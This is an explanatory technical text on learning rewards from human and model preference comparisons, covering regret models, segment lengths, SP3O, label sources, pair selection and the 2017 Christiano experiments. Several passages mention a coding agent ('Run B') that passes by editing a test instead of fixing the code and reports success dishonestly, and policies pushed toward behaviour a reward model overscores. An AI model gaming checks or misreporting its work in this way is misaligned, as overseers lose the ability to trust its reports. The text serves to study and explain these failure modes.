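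A program that learns rewards from segments of equal length can match every label and still produce an agent that never finishes its task. The opposite error makes an agent quit too early. A coding agent that decides when to stop would run commands indefinitely with the first error and report success after one command with the second. Adding a constant to every step's reward does no harm when all attempts have the same length, because they all gain the same amount. Knox and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain why researchers, including Christiano and colleagues, have so often forced their tasks to a fixed length.

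Comparisons can determine the constant if some segments continue past the end of the task. Suppose one segment reaches the goal in one step and then waits for two steps at a reward of 0, while another spends three steps walking. With the true rewards, the first scores −1 and the second −3. Adding 2 to every walking step but nothing to the waiting steps changes the scores to 1 and 3, which reverses the order. A judge who prefers the first segment therefore provides evidence against adding 2. In the 2023 experiments, including such segments moved the learned score of the best action closer to zero, but not all the way.

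Always taking the action with the highest learned score usually gave the same result as treating the scores as rewards and planning ahead. The results differed in only 75 of 1,080 runs. In 73 of those, the difference was in the direction predicted beforehand from whether the agent could gain a positive total score by walking in a circle. The mistake is therefore often harmless in small grids, but when it does cause trouble, it tends to affect when the agent stops.

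Knox and colleagues describe two more things that the choices of a judge who follows partial return may not reveal. One is how much risk is worth taking. Suppose a safe action earns 0, while a gamble has an even chance of winning W or losing 10. The gamble is worth taking only if W is above 10. A judge who always picks the higher partial return ranks the win first, the safe action second and the loss third, whether W is 9 or 11, so we can't tell from the choices which action is better. If the judge sometimes errs, and errs more often when the scores are close, this noise in the labels is useful because we can estimate W from the frequency of errors.

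If each segment is a single action, the labels also can't show how much the judge cares about the future. The discount factor γ drops out of the partial return, so the labels are compatible with any value of γ.

Choices that follow the regret model don't have these gaps. Knox and colleagues proved that an unlimited number of such choices, covering every possible pair of segments, determines which policies are optimal. A segment made up entirely of optimal actions has zero regret and every other segment has more, so the segments that no other segment beats show which actions are optimal in each state. The result covers only the environment in which the judge made the comparisons, and it assumes that the judge can recognise optimal behaviour. Different reward functions with the same optimal policies remain possible.

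### Judges who don't know the best behaviour

The main objection to the regret model is that it assumes people know the best way to do the task, when they often train agents because they don't. Knox and colleagues acknowledge this, and they designed the delivery game so that players could easily spot bad driving but would struggle to find the best route. The regret model still fitted better. But the game has a hundred squares and the players had practised it, which is very different from judging a fix to a large program written by strangers.

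A judge with false beliefs can also mislead the program about what the judge wants. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives the example of a judge who wants a robot to reach treasure and wrongly believes that the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left comes back on the right. The judge prefers a segment that heads left. A program that knows the grid doesn't wrap, and assumes the judge knows this too, concludes that there is a large reward on the left. Similarly, a judge who thinks 1900 was a leap year would prefer Run B's change to the test, and a program might conclude that the judge likes agents to edit tests.

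To fix this, they score a segment by its rewards plus V(s_T), the judge's own estimate of how much reward is still to come from the final state s_T. The program learns V along with the reward function, and V can be wrong. The false belief about the grid then ends up in V, and the reward function still describes the goal. They tested this on two simulated judges who wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a 5 × 5 grid, one of whom wrongly believed that the grid wrapped around. The program learned nearly the same reward function from each. But it needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the average error to a tenth of the range of the rewards, which is a lot for 25 squares.

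Learning takes much less effort when the compared segments end in the same state, because the judge's forecast of what follows is then the same for both and cancels, whatever the judge believes. Learning from such segments was also faster in the experiments. However, two attempts at a task rarely pass through exactly the same state unless someone arranges it.

The expected-future model, which Assmus and colleagues published later, answers the objection differently. Judges need to know only how this agent is likely to carry on, not what the best policy is, and watching the agent gives them some idea. This is easier but still demanding, because a few seconds of video may not show whether a robot usually falls off bridges. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that people extend an unfinished segment in their minds, and that their preference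 can reverse depending on whether they imagine it ending well or badly. The labels also go out of date, since a choice that depended on the robot's poor balance is no longer a good guide after the robot has learned to cross.

### Changing how people judge

Researchers can also try to change how people choose so that their preferences fit the model. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways of doing this with versions of the delivery game. They showed people each segment's partial return or regret, trained them to calculate one or the other, or only reworded the question. The usual question was "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage judging by partial return, they asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and for regret, "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

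Each experiment compared people who got the intervention with a control group. Each group had about 40 people when the numbers were on the screen, and nine or ten in the other experiments.

| What changed | Model people should follow | Did their choices fit it better? | Did the program learn a better reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores on the screen | Partial return | Yes | Yes |
| Scores on the screen | Regret | Yes | Yes |
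| Training in the same game | Partial return | Yes | No, a worse one |
| Training in the same game | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Training in one game, judging in another | Partial return | Yes | Yes |
| Training in one game, judging in another | Regret | No | Yes |
| Question | Partial return | Yes, slightly | Yes |
| Question | Regret | Slightly, perhaps by chance | Yes |
| Question, in a game with random events | Change in expected return | Slightly, perhaps by chance | Yes |
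| Question, in a game with random events | Regret | Unclear | Mixed |

Displaying the scores works but has no practical use, because anyone who could calculate them would already have the reward function. Training people is more realistic, but the effect of regret training did not carry over to a second game. The training may have been tiring, since people taught to use regret reported more trouble concentrating than those taught to add up rewards. The control group's choices in that game also already fitted the regret model fairly well, which left less room for improvement.

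In the third row, people who had learned to judge by partial return did so, but the program, which assumed partial return, oddly learned a worse reward from their choices than from the control group's. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the problems of identifying a reward from partial returns. If that is right, even a perfect match between judges and model isn't enough, because the judges' choices may not contain the information needed to identify the reward.

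Rewording the question is easy, but the effects were small and not always the intended ones. In the game with random events, asking "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to make people consider the change in expected return, but it shifted their choices significantly towards regret. With such small groups, the safest conclusion is that the wording can matter, and that anyone who collects comparisons should record the exact question.

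### One action, a few steps or the whole attempt

How much the judge has to guess depends on how much behaviour there is to compare. At one extreme, the judge compares two actions in the same state. *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2025) analyses this case with the Bradley–Terry model, using Q\*(s, a) as the hidden score and adding a factor for the judge's consistency. Because both actions start from the same state, V\* cancels, and apart from that factor this is the regret model for a one-step segment. The label shows which decision was better. If Run A opens the source file and Run B edits the test, a preference for Run A's action identifies where Run B went wrong.

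Single actions are hard to compare because their results haven't happened yet. Opening a file doesn't fix a bug, and is good only because of what the agent will probably do next. Partial return can't separate the two actions, since both would earn 0. The gap between two single actions can also be small. In the grid, one step towards the goal beats one step away by 2, so a judge who follows the regret model picks the better step 88% of the time, compared with 99.8% for three steps.

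At the other extreme, the judge compares whole trajectories and sees how each one turned out, so it doesn't need to forecast. But a choice between two trajectories carries at most one bit of information about all the actions in both, and it doesn't show which actions made the difference. In the whole-trajectory version of their method, Khorasani and colleagues multiply the probabilities of all the actions, so a label favouring a 500-step trajectory pushes up the probabilities of all 500 actions, including the mistakes. This averages out with enough pairs, because mistakes turn up more often in losing trajectories, but it may take a great many.

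Segments are a compromise between single actions and whole trajectories. A judge with time to look at 1,000 steps can compare one pair of 500-step trajectories, which gives at most one bit of information, or 25 pairs of 20-step segments, which give up to 25 bits. This advantage is smaller if the judge first has to learn what led up to each segment. A robot's position is usually clear from the video, but steps 200 to 219 of a programming session may make no sense to someone who hasn't read the first 199.

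SP3O, short for Segment Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a policy directly on pairs of segments, without a reward model. Each round has four stages:

1. The current policy makes a batch of attempts, and the program cuts them into segments of L steps.
2. The program pairs segments at random, whatever states they start from.
3. Several judges compare each pair. From the share p who prefer the first segment, the program calculates the gap in scores as log(p / (1 − p)).
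4. The program makes the actions in the better segment more likely and those in the worse one less likely, in proportion to the gap, with a limit on how far the policy can move in one update.

Random pairing can reward bad actions that start from a good position. In the grid, a segment that starts two steps from the goal and wanders to five steps away scores −8 if the agent then walks straight to the goal. A segment that starts twenty steps away and heads directly for the goal scores −20. The first wins despite its three bad steps, and the update makes those steps more likely. Regret would avoid this by taking the starting position into account. In SP3O the effect averages out, because a favourable position raises the scores of good and bad actions equally. Assmus and colleagues proved that if the judges forecast correctly, the expected first update in each round points in the same direction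 as it would with the true reward. But individual updates are noisier than they would be if both segments started from the same place.

How long should the segments be? If the judges can look at N steps per update, and their forecasts are wrong by at most ν, then with probability 1 − δ the error in the estimated value of the policy is at most

$$\frac{\sqrt{(L/N)\,\ln(2/\delta)}}{1-\gamma} \;+\; \nu\,\gamma^{L-1}$$

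The first part grows with L because longer segments mean fewer segments, and it doubles when segments are four times as long. The second part shrinks because the forecast starts later and discounting reduces its weight. With γ = 0.99, the forecast error keeps 96% of its weight for segments of 5 steps, 83% for 20 and 61% for 50. A larger budget N reduces only the first part, so longer segments should become worthwhile as judges look at more steps. The researchers found this pattern on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, where the best segment length rose with the number of steps the judges could see.

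The researchers also compared SP3O with online DPO, a version of DPO that collects new preference pairs from the current policy during training. Online DPO compared whole trajectories, and the pairs for each method contained the same total number of steps. As attempts got longer, online DPO got worse on HalfCheetah, while SP3O stayed level. On a simulated swimmer, online DPO got worse and SP3O improved, and on a simulated four-legged robot, both improved. For the longest attempts, SP3O beat online DPO on each robot with at least one of the three segment lengths tried.

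In the language-model test, the aim was to make the text of GPT-J, a small model from 2021, less toxic without moving it far from the original. SP3O split each text into sentences and compared those, and it consistently did better than online DPO. With longer texts, it also reduced toxicity sooner. The task favours segments because one can usually tell whether a sentence is toxic without knowing how the text ends, which isn't true of whether an agent was right to open a file.

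No people took part in any of these tests. For the robots, a program generated the labels from the true reward, and 50 simulated judges voted on each pair. For SP3O, the program also computed the judges' forecast by adding up the rewards the robot earned after the segment ended. Assmus and colleagues matched the number of steps in the pairs, but SP3O's labels also contained information about steps outside them. A person who saw only the segment would have to guess those later rewards, so SP3O would probably do worse with human judges than it did in the robot tests.

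## Where preference pairs come from and which are worth judging

In SP3O's robot tests, a program with access to the true reward labelled the pairs. Outside a simulator there is usually no such reward, so trainers have to get labels elsewhere. They also need two behaviours worth comparing. The sources of the labels and behaviours determine how much effort a pair takes to produce and how its label is likely to be wrong.

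### People as judges

In the oldest method, the agent generates both behaviours during training and people compare clips of them. The contractors who judged clips for Christiano and colleagues took three to five seconds per pair, and each experiment took 30 minutes to five hours of their time. Short clips are quicker to judge, but they leave out most of the attempt. Early in training, people often have no reason to prefer either clip, because both show a robot flailing on the floor.

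*ICPL* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cuts the number of comparisons by having a language model write the reward. In each of five rounds, the model writes six reward functions as code, a program trains an agent with each, and a person picks the best and worst of the six resulting videos. The model is shown which functions produced them before it writes the next six. Picking the best and worst settles nine of the 15 possible pairs in a round. Choosing among the five round winners takes four more comparisons, for a total of 49. Older methods, which learn a reward from scratch, needed more than 30 times as many comparisons to perform as well.

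That comparison used error-free labels from the tasks' own rewards, although Yu and colleagues also ran trials with people. ICPL also has to train 30 agents to get its 49 comparisons, so it suits tasks where simulation takes little compute and people's time is scarce.

A language-model agent acts by writing messages, some of which call tools, so people can judge it one message at a time. Meta used this procedure for its Llama 3 models, as *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes:

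1. An annotator sees two candidates for the agent's next message, both written for the same conversation so far.
2. The annotator picks the better one or, if both have major problems, edits one of them.
3. The chosen or edited message joins the conversation, any tool it calls returns a result, and the annotator judges the next message.

Judging each message separately shows which one was at fault, and the editing step handles pairs in which both candidates are bad. But the annotator has to make a judgement at every step and guess where each message will lead. Because the conversation always continues from a message that a person has approved, the pairs may also contain few examples of an agent recovering from its own mistakes.

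Users can supply labels too. Some websites show a user the work of two anonymous agents on the same request and ask which is better. The behaviours come from rival developers' agents, and the labels cost little because the user wanted the work anyway. But users mostly judge the finished product. Someone who asks an agent for a date library may not think to check that it handles February 1900, which had no leap day, and may prefer the agent with the more confident report.

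### Checks, experts and later results

An automatic check can label pairs without a judge. The agent attempts a task several times, a test suite separates the successes from the failures, and every success ranks above every failure. Labeling takes only computing time, but the labels repeat the check's mistakes. If a run passes by changing one of the tests, it will rank above an honest attempt that failed.

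The check produces pairs only when the agent sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that n attempts include at least one success and one failure is

$$1 - p^{n} - (1-p)^{n}$$

An agent that succeeds 10% of the time has an 18% chance of producing both a success and a failure in two independent attempts, and a 57% chance in eight. For an agent that succeeds 1% of the time, the chance in eight attempts is only 8%.

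When the agent almost never succeeds, trainers can use a run from an expert, either a person or a stronger model, as the winner and the agent's own failed run as the loser. Nobody needs to compare the runs, but the expert has to do each task once unless demonstrations already exist. The two runs also differ in almost every way, including style, so training may teach the agent to write like the expert without teaching it why its own attempt failed.

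Branching gives a much closer comparison. The trainer stops the agent in some state, tries two different actions from there, and lets the agent finish the task several times after each. The action followed by more successes is labeled better. Suppose the agent succeeds 70% of the time after opening the source file and 40% of the time after editing the test. With four continuations of each, opening the file gets more successes 71% of the time, the two tie 19% of the time, and the label is backwards 10% of the time. With 16 continuations of each, only about 2% of labels are backwards, but each pair takes 32 partial runs. The label also depends on the current policy, since an action can look bad only because this agent handles its consequences badly.

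### What a score loses when it becomes a pair

Labels from checks and branches record a measured result, not someone's comparison of the two behaviours. Many robot experiments, including SP3O's tests, also use such labels, computed from the true reward by a program called a "scripted teacher". Unlike a person's label, a computed label can't reflect anything the score doesn't measure, such as the dishonesty of Run B. A language model that agrees with a scripted teacher 95% of the time therefore agrees with a reward function, which may not match what people want.

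Turning scores into pairs is still useful because DPO needs pairs and because pairs remove differences in scale between tasks. A robot that walks four metres beats one that walks two, and a program that passes nine tests beats one that passes six, so nobody has to decide how to convert metres into tests. Pairs also discard the size of the gap between scores, which helps when a score ranks runs correctly but exaggerates the gaps. Real gaps are lost too, but trainers can avoid most of this loss by storing the original scores alongside the label.

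### When a 50% prediction is worth a label

Sixteen attempts at one task make 120 possible pairs, far more than most trainers can afford to have people judge. Suppose a program has fitted two reward models to the same labels, and both fit equally well. Model 1 has learned that the judge likes short changes to the code, and Model 2 that the judge likes new tests. The program gives each a 50% chance of being right. The table shows how likely each model thinks it is that the judge will pick the first behaviour in three new pairs:

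| Pair | Model 1 | Model 2 | Average | Information from one label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short fix against longer fix with a new test | 95% | 5% | 50% | 0.71 bits |
| Run A against Run B | 99% | 99% | 99% | 0 bits |
| Two fixes that differ only in a variable's name | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 bits |

If the judge picks the short fix, the chance that Model 1 is right rises from 50% to 95%. If the judge picks Run A over Run B, both models expected it and the chances stay at 50%. The last column is the expected information about which model is right:

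$$\text{information} = H(\bar p) - \tfrac{1}{2}\left[H(p_1) + H(p_2)\right], \qquad H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two models' predictions and p̄ is their average. H measures the uncertainty of a yes-or-no outcome, from 0 bits when it is certain to 1 bit when its probability is 50%. The first term is the uncertainty about the label, and the second is the uncertainty that would remain if the correct model were known. For the fixes that differ only in a variable's name, both terms are 1 bit, so the program can't predict the label, but the label wouldn't help it choose between the models.

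So the program should look for pairs on which its models' predictions differ, not just pairs with predictions near 50%. Christiano and colleagues used a simple version of this. They trained several reward models and sent judges the pairs on which the models' predictions varied most. This helped on some tasks but made results worse on others.

Even choosing pairs on which the models disagree works poorly when the judge can't tell which behaviour is better. Suppose the judge can't read code and chooses between the short and the longer fix at random. Either label will make the program 95% sure of one model, even though it was chosen at random. A program that looks only for average predictions near 50% will also keep asking about such pairs, because random labels keep the average there. Looking for disagreement wastes fewer labels in the long run, since reward models trained on enough random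 labels will all predict about 50% and so no longer disagree.

Trainers who already have rough scores often pair the best of several attempts with the worst. If the quality of attempts follows a bell curve, the best and worst of six are 2.5 standard deviations apart on average, compared with 1.1 for two attempts chosen at random. The judge will rarely get such a pair wrong, but will mostly confirm large differences. If the rough scores contain as much noise as real variation, the average gap in true quality falls to 1.8 standard deviations, because noise probably raised the highest score.

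### Choosing pairs before any labels exist

Companies often send pairs out for labelling in one large batch, before they have any reward models to disagree. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, worked out how to choose pairs in that situation. For each prompt, they generate many replies from the reference policy and select only some pairs for judging. They measure a trained policy by its expected reward minus the KL penalty. With enough labels, and under assumptions that include judges who follow the Bradley–Terry model, they proved that a DPO-trained policy's shortfall from the best policy is at most a constant times

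$$\frac{1}{n}\,\mathrm{tr}\!\left(I\,\Sigma^{\dagger}\right)$$

where n is the number of labels. They also proved that no way of estimating the policy from those labels can do better on average than a smaller constant times the same quantity. The matrix I measures how strongly each of the policy's parameters affects what it does. Σ measures how much the selected pairs reveal about each parameter, and Σ† is its inverse, ignoring directions that comparisons can't reveal.

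With two parameters, and pairs that each reveal only one of them, the trace becomes i₁/s₁ + i₂/s₂, where i₁ and i₂ are the parameters' importance and s₁ and s₂ are the shares of pairs used for each. If the first parameter matters nine times as much as the second, splitting the labels evenly gives 9/0.5 + 1/0.5 = 20. Using 75% of them for the first gives the minimum, 9/0.75 + 1/0.25 = 16, so the first parameter should get three times as many labels as the second, not nine times. Minimising the trace favours pairs whose replies differ in ways that affect the policy, regardless of how evenly matched the replies are.

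In a simulation with 200 prompts and 16 replies to each, this selection reduced the shortfall by 4–44% compared with Dope, an earlier method, and by 58–61% compared with ActiveDPO, which normally picks new pairs as training proceeds but here had to pick them all at once. In related simulations, the seemingly sensible rule of comparing the reference policy's most frequent replies did badly.

Han and colleagues also trained small language models. With 175 labelled pairs of film reviews, their selection method gave GPT-2-large a better trade-off between positive sentiment and distance from the reference policy. They then trained Pythia-2.8B on 50% or 60% of a pool of 160,800 chatbot pairs. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, training on the selected pairs produced better replies than training on the same number of arbitrary ones. However, arbitrary selection is a weak baseline, and the test covered only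 single replies. The method relies on behaviour being much easier to generate than to judge, which is less true of an agent whose every attempt takes hundreds of steps.

### Near-ties

Many trainers discard pairs in which the two replies are nearly equal in quality. Meta, for example, had annotators rate how much better the preferred reply was on a four-step scale from "marginally better" to "significantly better", then trained only on pairs from the top two steps.

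Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined how much data this kind of filter can remove in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*. They used two collections of paired chatbot replies, UltraFeedback (61,000 pairs) and one from Argilla (7,000 pairs), with labels based on scores that language models gave each reply. In both collections, about half the pairs had scores less than 1.0 apart. They divided UltraFeedback into three groups by score gap and trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each. Training on pairs with smaller gaps produced worse chatbots. One likely cause is that DPO can lower the probability of both replies when they are very similar.

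Their method, MixDPO, keeps the near-ties but trains on them differently. It first applies DPO to the pairs with larger gaps, then uses supervised training on the preferred replies from the 7,387 pairs with a gap below 0.5. Pang and colleagues report that MixDPO beats DPO and several of its variants on three chatbot benchmarks scored by model judges.

Supervised training makes the preferred reply more likely and ignores the other one, so a wrong label does little harm if both replies are good. But if both are bad, the model learns to imitate a bad reply. This could be a bigger problem for agents, because two failed runs can also have nearly equal scores.

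Near-ties give poor results, but there is still a case for asking about uncertain pairs, because an uncertain pair isn't always a near-tie. Two replies with scores of 4.0 and 4.2 are probably about equally good. The short and the longer fix in the earlier example had an average prediction of 50% because the reward models gave conflicting predictions, and the judge may well strongly prefer one of them. A program that stores only the average prediction can't distinguish the two cases.

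### Language models that judge robots

A language model can label thousands of pairs for a few dollars, but it has trouble comparing the near-identical failures that a robot produces early in training. Three methods handle such pairs differently.

*Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model* (2024) introduces RL-SaLLM-F, in which a language model reads the positions and movements of a simulated robot as text. The program double-checks the model's answers to make the labels less random. The model also writes an improved version of a trajectory, which the program labels as the winner without a judgement.

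That always gives a clear label, but the label can be wrong. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found in *PRIMT* that RL-SaLLM-F learned slowly at first on harder manipulation tasks. They attribute this to the difficulty of writing good movements directly as numbers, which makes it misleading to label the supposedly improved version the winner.

Jian, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *LAPP*, let the model answer that two segments are equally good or that it can't compare them, while telling it to use these answers sparingly. They also assume that a share ε of the labels, set at 15%, is random. If the reward model gives a probability P that the first segment wins, training uses

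$$P' = (1-\varepsilon)\,P + \frac{\varepsilon}{2}$$

With ε = 0.15, P′ stays between 7.5% and 92.5%, so one surprising label can't change the reward model much. In the example with the two fixes, a label preferring the short fix would raise the chance that Model 1 is right to 88% instead of 95%.

A full training run cost $2.50 to $3 with GPT-4o mini as the judge, compared with $40 to $50 with the larger GPT-4o. Two simulated robot hands learned to pour water from a kettle successfully 99% of the time, up from 92% with a hand-written reward alone. But Jian and colleagues added the learned reward to the hand-written one, so the 99% success rate doesn't measure the accuracy of the labels, and the 15% error rate is an assumption.

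PRIMT uses two models to label each pair. A language model compares the numerical data, and a vision-language model, which can interpret images, compares still frames. Each model judges the pair several times in shuffled order and reports its confidence. If the models agree and at least one is confident, PRIMT uses their label. If they disagree, it gives more weight to the vision-language model when the frames look different, and to the language model when one movement is much jerkier than the other. If neither is confident, the label is "indecision".

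The two models make different mistakes. In one pair of attempts to open a door, the language model classified both as successes, while the vision model detected that one door was still shut. In another pair, both doors stayed shut and the frames were too similar for the vision model to choose between them, but the language model detected that one gripper had moved steadily towards the handle.

PRIMT also tries to avoid creating ambiguous pairs. Before training, a language model writes programs that move the robot sensibly, though not always successfully, so that the judges can compare random movements with something better. Later, when one attempt is clearly better than another, the model makes a slightly worse copy of it by changing a single step, such as adding a hesitation before the robot grasps a block, so that the pair differs at a known step. PRIMT keeps the copy only if the model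 judges it worse.

With both judges and the generated attempts, PRIMT gave more labels that matched those from the true reward and left fewer pairs undecided. On two of eight tasks, it trained better agents than the true-reward labels did, probably because the agents trained on true-reward labels didn't have the generated attempts.

### Ties, repeated labels and agreement

Christiano and colleagues kept "equally good" labels but discarded "cannot tell", with good reason. Counting "cannot tell" as a tie would teach the reward model that an excellent run and a terrible one are equal whenever the judge couldn't follow either. LAPP keeps the two answers separate, while PRIMT combines them.

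People also differ in how readily they call a tie. When annotators compared the aesthetic quality of works in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), some never called a tie and others called one for up to 25.7% of pairs. Annotators who called more ties agreed less with the consensus, which suggests that some were missing real differences. *PADMÉ* (2026), which collects comparisons of agents' conversations, has no tie option. Annotators must pick a side and then rate their confidence at 0, 50 or 100, where 0 means a guess. This records a weak preference if there is one, and a trainer can still discard the guesses.

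Discarding uncertain labels can remove a lot of data. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) asked people whether an agent should answer a question directly or first call a tool for newer information. They could say they were unsure but leaned one way. Dropping cases without a confident consensus left 3,016 of 5,592. The remaining cases make a clean test but exclude borderline decisions, where an agent may most need guidance.

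When two people disagree, they may want different things or one may have made a mistake. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026) distinguishes these cases by showing the same person the same scene and possible robot actions twice. If two people each repeat their own answer, they probably have different preferences. If someone changes their answer, they are probably inconsistent. If a person gives the same answer to 82% of repeated pairs and the errors are independent, each answer departs from their usual view about 10% of the time, because 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82.

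*Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well people agree about agents' runs. Two annotators independently chose the better of two tool-using runs in 291 pairs. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.86 for refusing unsafe requests, 0.81 for knowing when tools don't help, 0.75 for recovering from errors and 0.71 for complex planning. If each answer is equally common, a kappa of 0.71 means the annotators agreed on about 86% of the complex-planning pairs.

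Unfiltered pairs would probably give lower figures. Wang and colleagues paired runs that three model judges had scored at least one point apart on a five-point scale, then kept only the pairs whose order was confirmed by a separate direct comparison. The runs in their benchmark were also fairly short, with a median of nine turns and a maximum of 64.

Model judges did much worse on the same benchmark. The best, Qwen-Plus, averaged 70% accuracy, and GPT-5 got only 46% on the harder multi-turn planning tasks, where guessing would get 50%. Accuracy fell sharply on long inputs, and several judges dropped below chance once the input passed 32,000 tokens, or very roughly 24,000 words. Judges that read both runs together lost accuracy faster than reward models that scored each run separately, probably because they had to read twice as much at once. Stronger models have come out since, so model judges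 may do better now.

Agreement on whether a single run succeeded is also fairly high. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), people who watched the same phone agent agreed 88.4% of the time. In *iOSWorld* (2026), a model judge agreed with each of four people at a kappa of at least 0.64.

People agree much less about where a long run went wrong. For *LongRCA Bench* (2026), computer science students looked for the step that caused an agent to fail. Two students who read the same run named the same step 40.3% of the time, and their answers were more than 20 steps apart 38.1% of the time. A trainer who wants to know which action to discourage may therefore learn more by branching from several suspicious steps than by asking people to identify the mistake.

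## Turning comparisons into a reward for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning needs a numerical reward for each action or attempt, but a preference pair records only which of two behaviours was preferred. Trainers have two main ways to get the reward. They can fit a reward model to previously collected comparisons and train the agent on the model's scores, or they can have a judge rank several new attempts at the same task during training and base each attempt's reward on its rank.

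### The 2017 loop

Christiano and colleagues wanted to train agents that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far more than anyone could watch. They had people compare a small number of short clips, fitted a reward model to the answers, and let the model score everything else. Three processes run at the same time:

1. The policy acts in the environment, and a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm updates it to increase the predicted reward.
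2. The program cuts clips from the resulting trajectories and sends pairs of them to a person. It considers ten times as many pairs as it sends, and picks those on which three reward models disagree most.
3. The program refits the reward models to the comparisons collected so far.

The first clips come from an untrained policy that acts at random. On the robot tasks, comparisons of these clips made up a quarter of the total. The labeling rate then gradually falls, so that the reward model is usable early but can still adapt as the agent reaches new situations.

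The reward model r̂ gives a number for each step. Fitting means choosing r̂ to minimise

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{\text{pairs}} \log \hat P(\text{winner} \succ \text{loser})$$

where P̂ is the Bradley–Terry probability, with the clips' total predicted rewards as their scores. Suppose the model gives one clip a total of 1 and another a total of 2, and the judge prefers the first. The model gave that answer a probability of 27%, so the loss is 1.31, and the update widens the gap in the first clip's favour with a strength of 1 − 0.27 = 0.73. If the judge had preferred the second clip, the loss would have been 0.31 and the strength 0.27. Surprising labels therefore change the model most. To limit the damage from slips, the researchers assumed that 10% of answers were random, the same kind of correction that LAPP later used.

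Each label applies to a whole clip, but the model has to learn a reward for each step. This is possible because the same kinds of steps recur in many clips. In the table-tennis game Pong, for example, clips in which the ball passes the opponent's paddle usually win their comparisons, whatever else happens in them, so the model that best fits the labels gives that moment a high reward.

The contractors' instructions were to pick the clip "in which better things happen" and to consider only events they saw in it. In effect, they were judging by partial return, as the formula assumes. They also had a written guide for each task. The guide for the one-legged robot Hopper, for example, put moving right first and used height as the tiebreaker. Most of the experiments therefore tested whether comparisons can convey a goal that someone has already put into words.

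### What a few hundred labels achieved

The researchers used the true reward to measure the agents' performance on standard tasks, but the agents never saw it. The researchers also trained agents to do three new things for which no reward existed.

| Task | Human labels | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 each | Nearly as good as training on the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | Clear learning on most games, but often below training on the true reward |
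| Hopper doing backflips | 900 | Repeated backflips, landing upright |
| Half-Cheetah moving on one leg | 800 | Moved forward on one leg |
| Staying level with other cars in Enduro, a driving game | About 1,300 | Stayed almost exactly level for much of the time |

On Atari, the 5,500 pairs of clips contain 275,000 steps in total, about 0.55% of the 50 million training steps. The researchers estimated that five hours of labelling at the US minimum wage would cost $36, compared with about $25 for the computing. Reducing the labelling further would therefore have saved little money.

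Human labels were usually somewhat less useful than labels computed from the true reward. On the robot tasks, they ranged from half as efficient to equally efficient, except on the four-legged Ant, where they worked better. The contractors had been told to prefer clips in which the Ant stood upright, and this helped the robot more than the true reward's bonus for staying upright. In Enduro, people rewarded any progress towards passing a car, so the agent learned before it had managed to pass one. In the puzzle game Qbert, the agent trained on human labels never beat the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. Each result with human labels comes from a single run, and the researchers themselves labelled two of the robot tasks and all three new behaviours.

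The researchers also changed one part of the method at a time, using computed labels. One of these tests gave the earlier result that comparisons worked better than scores on the robot tasks but not consistently on Atari. The scores were each clip's true total reward, so the advantage can't come from people being better at comparing than at scoring. More likely, exact totals were hard to fit on the robot tasks because the size of the rewards varied widely. On Atari, the program reduced each reward to little more than its sign, which avoids this difficulty.

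Clips also worked much better than single frames on the robot tasks, the only tasks where the researchers tested this. Longer clips gave more information per comparison but less per frame. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what was happening, so the researchers used the shortest length at which viewing time grew in proportion to clip length.

### Why the labels have to keep coming

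In another test, the program collected all its labels at the start of training, which worked badly. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played endless rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. An untrained player loses many points and wins few, so early clips provide plenty of evidence that missing the ball is bad but little evidence about how to win points. As the agent improved, it reached situations not covered by the reward model's training comparisons.

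Training on a reward model changes the policy's behaviour, so a model that is accurate for the current policy may be wrong about later versions. Training will then push the policy towards behaviour that the model scores too highly. New labels on the current policy's behaviour can correct these errors. On Atari, the program also kept only the latest 3,000 labels, so that new ones had enough influence.

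This keeps the reward model accurate for the agent it is training, but the model may be useless for training another. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, tested this by freezing finished reward models and using each to train new agents from scratch. They used Half-Cheetah, with synthetic labels sampled from the Bradley–Terry model using the true reward. They varied how long the original agent trained between rounds of labelling but kept the number of comparisons the same.

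With more training, the original agents earned more true reward, but new agents trained on their reward models earned less. The likely cause is the mix of labelled clips. With eight million training steps, the original agent soon ran well, so most of the clips showed good running, whereas the clips from one million steps ranged from poor to good. A reward model fitted mostly to good running provides little information about how a new agent, which starts untrained, should improve.

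A reward model that has to train other agents needs labels on both clumsy and skilled play. The Pong agents lacked labels on skilled play, and the new Half-Cheetah agents lacked labels on clumsy play. Discarding old labels, as the Atari program did, would probably make a reward model worse at training other agents.

McKinney and colleagues also studied a small grid with two rooms, where the agent earned reward for staying in the inner one. The original agents rarely visited the outer room, so the reward models had little data about it and sometimes gave high rewards there by accident. Some new agents trained on a single reward model did much better than the original agent, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. Averaging five reward models fixed this, because their accidental errors were in different places and partly cancelled. It is unclear whether averaging helps as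 much on harder tasks. In the grid, training the original agent for longer didn't cause the failures seen in Half-Cheetah.

This becomes a problem when a developer wants to reuse old comparisons to train a new, larger model. A trainer who needs only the original agent can discard the reward model and avoid the problem.

### Higher scores and worse behaviour

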